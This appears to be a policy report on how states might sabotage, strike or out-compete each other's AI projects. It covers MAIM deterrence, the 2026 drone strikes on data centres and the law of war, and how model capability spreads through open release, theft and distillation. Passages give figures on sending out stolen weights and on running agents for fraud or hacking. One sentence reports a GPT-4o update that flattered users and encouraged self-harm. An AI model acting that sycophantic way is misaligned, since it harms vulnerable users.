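A state with little AI of its own may pose the greatest danger. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Russia would also have few AI projects for rivals to sabotage in return, so MAIM's threat of mutual sabotage would hardly restrain it.

A state that has fallen behind could also steal its rival's model weights. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal American weights if it wanted to, which would let it stay close without attacking anything. The defender who replied to them counts this as a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would not close the gap, because China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute and the United States has 72 percent, so China could run only about a seventh as many copies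 of the same model. Theft also creates another copy of the weights that someone else could steal.

### Hardened and underground data centres

A state that fears sabotage can protect its data centres, hide them or put them underground. Dispersing training over many sites would also make a project harder to find and stop. MAIM's defenders and its critics at RAND disagree most about these measures, because the defenders want AI projects to remain vulnerable and the critics want to protect them.

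Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary one takes two years, the underground version would take six to ten. A country that built underground would fall behind rivals that didn't, unless those rivals lost their exposed sites to attack. Large data centres are also difficult to hide because they give off so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that built underground anyway and refused inspections would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions.

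Building a training site could provoke an attack. A rival that expects to be unable to attack the site by 2032 has a reason to strike in 2031, even if no AI has been trained there yet. Israel faced similar pressure over Iraq's Osirak reactor and destroyed it before it began operating.

Cheaper training could make projects easier to hide. A reader of Delaney's review calculated that if developers need only a third as much computation each year as the year before to get the same result, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. Almost any government could hide a project of that size. Frontier models would still need far more, so falling costs matter mainly when a government wants to keep others from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to automate AI research.

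Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and disperse and harden their data centres so that an attack would fail. MAIM's defenders oppose such protection because it would make attacks fail. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the United States should be able to survive the arrival of human-level AI, whoever builds it first, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

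Which side is right depends mostly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, with faster gains in some fields than others, and no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. If so, a state loses little by letting its rival's data centres become safe from attack, and both avoid a pointless war. If one project could pull far ahead within months, as MAIM's defenders fear, hardening its sites would remove the last means of stopping it. Nobody can settle this in advance, but building underground takes years, so a government that watches for construction could put off its decision for a while and still have time to respond.

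### Models, exercises and official positions

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. The numbers below are invented to show the structure, with the American result first.

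| | China shows restraint | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

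Repeating such a game often makes cooperation possible, because each side can punish the other later. With these numbers, cooperation can last if each side thinks there is at least an even chance of another round. A decisive new weapon could end the game, which makes the promise of future cooperation worth less. Root finds that the prospect of such weapons and preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable, and that repetition also makes it less stable in his version of the game. Cooperation becomes more attractive when he adds dangers to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

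Root's model supports the prediction that states will sabotage each other, but it gives little reason to hope that this will keep the peace.

Abecassis reports similar results from two tabletop games about superintelligence, in which human players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game. The games are better evidence of what people in those positions might choose than of how well sabotage works, because the organisers decide how much damage each attack does.

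Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more. But by his definitions the delay happens at the second step, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of the delay and a 25 percent chance that the United States also backs down. These are one analyst's guesses. The same reader who estimated future training costs put the chance of a regime of low-level sabotage at about 60 percent.

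Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted MAIM as policy. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither government seemed to see a decisive moment coming, and that Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might try to keep China from building human-level AI. It also warns that such AI may arrive neither suddenly nor visibly, and advises Washington to prepare to steal the technology if China builds it first.

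Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Officials could use that channel for the discussions of red lines that MAIM requires, or for the promises not to attack that Mazarr prefers.

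## Strikes on data centres in 2026 and the law of war

In 2026, states at war began to bomb each other's data centres. Iran hit Amazon sites in two Gulf states, a missile hit an Iranian bank's data centre in Tehran, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's sites. The strikes interrupted banking, shopping and government services, and some customers permanently lost their data. The strikes are weaker evidence about AI, because none of them hit a site known to train frontier models, and the one reported loss of scarce AI chips may not have happened.

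### Iran, Amazon and Bank Sepah

On 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A strike near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, damaged it as well. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, calls the strikes the first physical attack on a public cloud. The sites lost power, and water from the fire suppression systems added to the damage. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services.

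AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power and cooling, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. This works well against accidents such as fires, which don't spread between zones, but an attacker can hit several zones on the same night. The drones struck two of the three Emirati zones, and the whole Bahrain region went offline when it lost a second zone in April.

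Six months after the first strikes, AWS gave up on restoring anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It is still working on the other two Emirati zones and will next report on Bahrain in early 2027. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS advised customers in March to move their work to other regions, and that most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone there failed. If both Bahrain zones had failed on the same night, many more customers would have depended on whatever backups they had elsewhere.

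Iran's aim is unclear. Its Revolutionary Guard told state media that it wanted to identify what part the sites played in supporting enemy forces. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used them, and suggests that Iran also wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life. In July the Guard said it had hit Amazon's data centre in Bahrain again in response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026). The next day, an Iranian military spokesman claimed that Iran had destroyed a large data centre in the Emirates, the Israeli site MigNews reported. Both claims rest on Iran's word, and Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for months.

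The Tehran strike came in the early hours of 11 March. A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), described the target as an administrative building linked to Bank Sepah, a large state bank with ties to the military. The Persian-language site Gooya News carried a more specific report that the missile hit the data centre of the bank's computing subsidiary. Bank Sepah confirmed the loss of a vital building, and state media reported that at least one employee was killed.

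Iran blamed the United States and Israel. Bank Sepah was probably attacked because it pays Iran's armed forces, and Yeshiva World News' *Airstrike Hits Iranian Military Bank Data Center* relays a report that it was processing military salaries at the time. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank's services the day before, so outsiders can't tell how much of the outage the missile caused or how long its effects lasted. Iran responded by threatening banks linked to the United States and Israel and warning people in the region to stay a kilometre away from banks.

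### Russia and Ukraine

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres repeatedly from September. In about two weeks it damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. The Russian defence ministry usually gives a military reason for such strikes, for example that a site processed intelligence or carried the army's internet traffic. It also gave a military reason for the strike on a data centre in Dnipro on 2 December. The Russian technology site CNews reported that the extent of the damage there was unknown. The companies whose sites were hit also had civilian customers, and two popular file-sharing sites went offline when the strikes damaged the servers hosting them.

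The outages in Ukraine seem to have been fairly short. One attack briefly left 100,000 households without internet, and some data centres suspended work, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Ukraine already kept critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the harm. It is now moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. Permanent losses are hard to establish because a government under attack has good reason to hide them.

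Ukraine struck back in October. Three of the targets belonged to Yandex, often called Russia's Google. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the attacks, but said that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" to strikes on its own data centres. The dates in the table come from an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

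| Date | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; whole site shut down |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Whole site shut down |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo (unfinished) | Extent of damage unclear |
| 18 October | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Extent of damage unclear |

Yandex, which had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, lost three in four days. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a source familiar with the company's systems, who said that losing one site does little harm, losing two causes serious problems and losing three threatens the core services. Payments, taxis and online shops failed across Russia, courts reportedly postponed hearings, and the outages reached Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia.

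By 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, the business daily Vedomosti reported. Experts expect it to take about six months to replace the damaged equipment. Yandex arranged for other cloud companies to take some of its customers' work, and Russian companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*. Russia had made itself more vulnerable by requiring companies to store data inside the country, the opposite of Ukraine's policy.

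Yandex could not recover 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data, which may be roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Similarly, a developer that keeps a copy of a model's weights elsewhere would still have them if the original were lost. The weights of Kimi K3 take up only 1.4 terabytes.

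The strike on Sberbank's data centre site at Balakovo comes closest of these to an attack on AI production. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is still building the centre, which is due to open in 2027 and will house a new supercomputer, according to a Russian newspaper quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*. It is unclear whether the strike will delay the opening. The bank said its services were running normally, but users reported trouble with several, including its AI service, GigaChat. The regional governor said the wider attack on the area that night killed a woman and damaged several homes, UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank* reports.

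### Whether Yandex lost its AI chips

Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. They use Nvidia's A100 chip, which is several generations old, but Russia still can't easily replace it because Western sales bans cover it. The two machines at Sasovo have 2,688 of these chips, according to Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026).

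An early investigation by the news outlet T-invariant, summarised in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), found that soot had got into the servers, that cleaning them could take half a year and that replacing ruined A100s would take years. On 26 October, however, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places to continue training models. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports the statement without outside confirmation. Yandex had an obvious motive to reassure investors, since it withdrew its revenue forecast three days later. But unlike its critics, it had access to the machines, so the loss is unproven.

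Even a total loss would have removed only a small share of the world's AI compute. Judging by the speeds that CNews lists, the three supercomputers have about 3,900 chips. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so the chips together equal about 1,200 H100s, or 0.006 percent of the AI compute that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. At 40 percent of full speed, the three supercomputers would need nearly eight months to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V4.

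The damage to Yandex's ordinary servers may have further reduced its AI capacity. A Yandex executive told Forbes in September that an automatic system switches some servers to training models at night, when fewer people use the company's services. Attackers who hit a site with such servers reduce both training and inference, even if they meant to disrupt only one.

Commentators disagree about how the strikes affected Russian AI. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that they put Russia far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* also expects a setback for Russia, but almost no effect on the global race. It expects the setback partly because it assumed, before Yandex's statement, that the A100s were at risk. The effect depends largely on how far behind Russia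 already was. Sberbank puts the lag behind American and Chinese developers at six to nine months, while a university close to the Kremlin has put it at as much as three to five years.

### What the strikes did to Gulf AI plans

Iran's drones may have affected AI most by changing what the Gulf states plan to build. The Emirates had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with about 80 times the power of Yandex's Kaluga site. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* lists that site as Russia's largest data centre, at 63 megawatts. Sources told Reuters that Emirati officials now expect to spread the project over several sites across the country. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* adds that the officials are considering air defences and blast-resistant concrete, and may put some data centres underground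 or inside mountains.

So far, the strikes have changed the project's design more than they have deterred investment. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, is going ahead with some extra protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due this year. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how much time they would add. The delay could be serious if much of the campus goes underground, since underground data centres take several times as long to build.

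The Emirates have reason to expect further attacks. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target, and in October the country's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. The revised plan resembles the dispersal and hardening that critics of MAIM at RAND recommend for American and Chinese training sites.

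### No frontier training site among the targets

None of the sites hit in 2026 is known to train frontier models. Yandex's three supercomputers together have about as much computing power as 1,200 H100s, while xAI's Colossus 1 data centre has as much as about 300,000. The Balakovo site was unfinished, and the damaged Amazon sites sold general cloud services. The strikes therefore don't show how long a frontier developer would take to recover. Amazon's customers mostly needed ordinary servers in another region. A developer in the middle of a large training run would need tens of thousands of linked AI chips during a shortage, so it might wait much longer unless it could use chips from its own consumer services.

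The strikes show that cheap drones can put a large data centre out of action. Data centres are big, immobile and mostly above ground, and even a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. Neither Russia nor the Gulf states managed to protect all of theirs. But those sites, unlike most American or Chinese training sites, were within range of an enemy's drones.

The 2026 strikes also provide little evidence about whether attacking a training site would start a war, because all the attackers were already fighting one. None of the governments involved said that it wanted to slow its enemy's AI.

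### What counts as a military objective

The law of war governs how states fight, whoever started the war, but it does not give them permission to start one. A state that sabotaged or bombed a rival's training site in peacetime, as MAIM envisages, would first have to justify using force, normally as self-defence under the United Nations Charter, and fear of what a model might do in a few years is a weak basis for that claim.

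Once a war has begun, the main rule on targets is Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An attacker may hit an object only if it passes both parts of a test:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

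"Use" means what the object does now, and "purpose" means what its owner intends to do with it later. If it is unclear whether a normally civilian object serves the military, the attacker must presume it does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes these rules, says in its commentary on the Protocol that a merely potential advantage does not justify an attack. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the United States uses much the same definition, and most lawyers think its core binds every state as customary law.

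Many data centres are dual-use, with military and civilian customers in the same building. The treaty has no separate category for these. If the military use passes the test, the building is a military objective, however many civilians depend on it. Under the proportionality rule, an attack is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers judge this by what the attacker could reasonably have known beforehand.

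The proportionality rule is hard to apply to data centres. Deaths and wrecked civilian equipment clearly count as civilian harm, but a day without card payments probably doesn't, unless it leads to something worse. The status of lost data is disputed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object" in the legal sense, while the ICRC wants protection for essential civilian data. On the majority's view, the files that Yandex's customers lost would hardly count.

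An attacker also struggles to find out what a data centre is used for. RUSI points out that the big cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where each client's software runs, and that work can move between sites almost without interruption. This makes both parts of the test harder to meet. The attacker can't be sure that the enemy's software is in the building, and gains little from destroying it if the software restarts elsewhere. In the Gulf and Russia, customers with backups or a second site lost least. Armed forces ought to be among the best prepared, so civilians would probably bear most of the loss.

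The reasons governments gave in 2026 fit these rules poorly. The Revolutionary Guard's stated reason was to find out what the Amazon sites were doing, but an attacker has to check that before it strikes. Russia's claims about Ukrainian sites would satisfy the first half of the test if they were true, but a ministry's statement isn't evidence. Zelensky's "mirror-like" response is easy to understand politically, but Article 52 also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need to show that Russian forces used the Yandex sites. At Sasovo, where the data centre occupies the former premises of a sanctioned machine-tool maker with defence customers, Ukraine might argue instead that it was aiming at that company.

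### War-sustaining industry

States disagree about how closely a target must be tied to the fighting. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* accepts as targets objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining" capability. American lawyers trace the idea to the Civil War, when Union forces destroyed the cotton that paid for Confederate arms. The United States later bombed oil tankers and stores of cash that financed the Islamic State group.

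The ICRC interprets "military action" more narrowly. Under its interpretation, an ammunition factory or a depot that fuels tanks contributes to military action. An export industry does not become a target merely because its taxes help pay for the army, since its sales are too indirectly connected to the fighting.

The American view has some logic, because an army without money will eventually run out of ammunition, and cutting off its income may kill fewer people than fighting it. But almost everything in a modern economy helps pay for a war. AI makes this problem worse, because if companies throughout an economy rely on the same data centres, nearly every large data centre sustains the war effort and the rule no longer protects much. Bank Sepah shows how the American view differs from the ICRC's. Paying soldiers' wages plausibly sustains a war, but on the ICRC's reading a payroll computer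 is probably too far from the fighting to be a lawful target.

### Applying the rules to chip plants, training sites and military AI

A plant that makes chips for missiles is part of the arms industry, and both sides of the dispute would accept it as a target. Most plants that make advanced chips, however, mainly serve civilian customers such as phone makers and cloud companies. On the narrower view, an attacker would have to connect a plant's output to military action and then show a definite military advantage. Showing that advantage is difficult in a short war, because new AI chips would keep shipping for nearly four months after the last wafer and the enemy's installed chips would run for years. The case for an attack is stronger in a long war, when the enemy needs to replace the weapons it has lost.

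On the American view, a plant could qualify as a military objective because its exports support the economy. This is awkward for the United States, because China could use the same reasoning to defend a strike on TSMC. Proportionality would offer limited protection, because harm to workers on shift and people living nearby would count, but the worldwide chip shortage, which would probably be the greatest harm, mostly would not.

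A commercial training site is civilian while it makes products for ordinary customers. It could become a military objective by its purpose if the armed forces intended to use the model, and a contract for a targeting system would be good evidence of such intent. The possibility that a model might one day give its owner a decisive advantage is a much weaker ground for attack, because the ICRC's commentary excludes potential advantages. The legal case is therefore weakest early on, when an attack would achieve most. By the time the armed forces are using the model, the evidence is good, but destroying the training site no longer removes the weights. Attacking an unfinished site such as Balakovo is harder still to justify. It was meant to host government services as well as banking, but that alone doesn't make it military.

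An attacker has the most legal freedom to strike a data centre when it runs an army's AI during a war. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, runs on a public cloud, and AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses. A data centre running such a system contributes to military action through its use. If the army is the only customer, the main legal question is how many people the attack would hurt. If the army shares the building, the attacker also has to weigh the harm to the other customers. The attacker should then choose a less destructive method, such as a cyberattack, if it would work about as well.

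A government can protect its civilians by putting military AI in separate buildings away from cities, and the Protocol requires its parties to do this as far as feasible. But separate buildings are easier for an enemy to identify and lack the spare capacity of a large cloud, so armies have a strong practical reason to keep sharing data centres with civilian customers.

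## How AI capability spreads across many owners

Withholding or destroying something works best when few people have it. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips, and not many more have trained a frontier model, but a great many organisations can run a good one. Governments can therefore slow the development of new models by pressuring a few companies, while more organisations keep acquiring existing models.

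### Who owns and uses the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

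The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000. Adding those to the roughly one million that Chinese companies bought openly gives China between 7 and 13 percent of the world's stock.

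Many owners rent out their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The table shows how much compute the five largest American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
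| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Together they used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then running. Much of the rest was used to select advertisements and social media posts, or to serve the cloud companies' other customers. A government that took chips away from one developer would also have to stop it from renting some of these chips instead.

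No single site holds much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. That is about 3.5 percent of the AI computing power manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

### How many developers train the largest models

By mid-2025, twelve developers had probably trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Seven were American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Epoch AI listed 33 such models and could not rule out that another 22 had passed the threshold. Of the listed models, only xAI's Grok-3 and, on a much rougher estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

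Both counts must be higher now. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. Kimi K3 would have passed it after about 16 trillion training tokens, half as many as DeepSeek used for its V4 model. For the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, there is only a forecast. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI predicted that about 30 models would exceed it by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030.

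The number of developers near the frontier grows much more slowly, because the compute needed to stay near it keeps rising. In a typical year since 2010, only three notable models used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest training run, and extrapolating the trend gives about 11 in 2030. A government trying to stop the next frontier model therefore has few developers to watch, but one worried about an ability that takes a fixed amount of training compute has more to watch every year.

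Nearly all of these developers are in the United States and China. Using Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, Poleg finds that the two countries account for almost all the estimated compute used to train notable models.

Counting large training runs also misses developers who get close to the frontier with less compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147. According to data Epoch AI publishes with the index, Grok 4's training run used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's, though the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative. The tests may also overstate the newer model's ability. Even so, a developer with a small fraction of the leader's compute seems to have reached a similar level about six months later. Moonshot had the benefit of better training methods and everything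 other developers had released by then.

### How ability leaves its maker

**Open release** spreads a model fastest. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and by early 2026 people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026). The paper contrasts this model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. When outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, and the paper points to thousands of modified text models whose makers did so.

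**Theft** also needs little more than access to the file. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about nine days, which might give someone time to notice it.

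The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who had permission to use the model. Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Spies would keep a stolen model to themselves, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence that states rarely steal weights. The EU requires developers of the largest models to protect them against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

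In **distillation**, a developer can collect training material by asking a strong model many questions, without breaking into anything. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used the output of its own R1 model to improve small models from the Llama and Qwen families. DeepSeek reported that a version with 32 billion parameters solved 73 percent of the problems in a hard school mathematics contest, compared with 80 percent for R1, which is about 20 times larger.

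A model distilled from another model's answers may lack abilities that those answers seldom show. Kimi K3 is much worse than the best American models at attacking software, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation could explain the gap if American models usually refuse to write attacks for their customers, because their answers would then contain few examples to learn from. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this without knowing what data the company used to train Kimi K3.

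**Independent rediscovery** means another developer reaches the same ability through its own work. The research firm SemiAnalysis finds that open-weight models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, about 16 months after OpenAI offered its model to developers. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Followers should have an easier time than leaders because they know what is possible and can skip some failed experiments. This could save a lot of compute, since most of what OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If followers use less compute on experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of their total. Epoch AI finds this pattern at the Chinese developer MiniMax but not at its competitor Z.ai, so the evidence is inconclusive.

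Outsiders often can't tell which route a developer took. For a single release, a company may read its competitors' papers, hire their staff, start from another developer's open-weight model and distil a different company's product. Blocking one route therefore delays the company less than that route's apparent contribution would suggest.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish estimates of the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the source of its figure in the table, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is the source of the last two Epoch AI figures.

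| What was compared (2026) | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields, April | CAISI | 8 months |
| Hacking ability, July | UK AISI | 4–7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| Hacking ability, October | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

The four-month lag is the most widely quoted figure and probably the least reliable. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the last date when no closed model was clearly better. Because test scores are uncertain, it refits the index many times on random samples of them and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. This threshold favors the open model, and requiring a higher score outright raises the lag to six months.

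The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Developers can also tune their models to do well on public tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests. On a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

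User ratings can mislead in the same direction. When Kimi K3 came out, users who compared answers on the Arena website ranked it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser's software (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so in about 20 of the tasks.

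Kimi K3 was still capable enough to be a concern. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, so this is weak evidence that the model could attack a well-protected company, but many real networks are poorly protected. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly tested model scored zero on one of its harder tests at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of the test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved parts of it that summer.

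None of these estimates covers models that developers keep to themselves. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so open-weight models trail the best existing models by more than the table shows. This hardly matters to a government worried about what criminals can download, but it matters more to one that wants to know how far ahead a rival's best laboratory is.

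### What it takes to run a copy

Running the one-terabyte model takes much more equipment than storing it, because its weights have to fit in the chips' memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that takes at least thirteen chips (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). An operator would probably use two servers of eight chips each, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would halve the file and cut the minimum to seven chips.

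How many more chips the operator needs depends on how much work the model does. If the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token, each token takes 100 billion FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, running at 20 percent of that peak, can then produce 2,000 tokens a second. The table doesn't include the extra capacity needed for long inputs and busy hours.

| Use | Tokens a day | Chips needed |
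|---|---|---|
| One person, 10,000 tokens a day | 10 thousand | 13 |
| 200 AI agents, 10 million each | 2 billion | 13 |
| A million people, 10,000 each | 10 billion | 58 |
| A million AI agents, 10 million each | 10 trillion | 58,000 |

Hardware is a serious obstacle only in the last row. A gang with thirteen chips can run about two hundred agents all day, enough for fraud or for probing company networks. A state that wants AI to do the work of a large part of its civil service or army needs tens of thousands of chips, and far more if the model is bigger or the inputs are long.

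No register lists the organisations that can run a near-frontier model, but there must be thousands of them. CAISI ran one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cloud chips. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, sixteen cost about $35,000 a month, which many companies and universities could afford. Customers who don't want to manage chips can pay by the token, since all the large American cloud companies also offer open-weight models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A long hacking test that cost UK AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models would have cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

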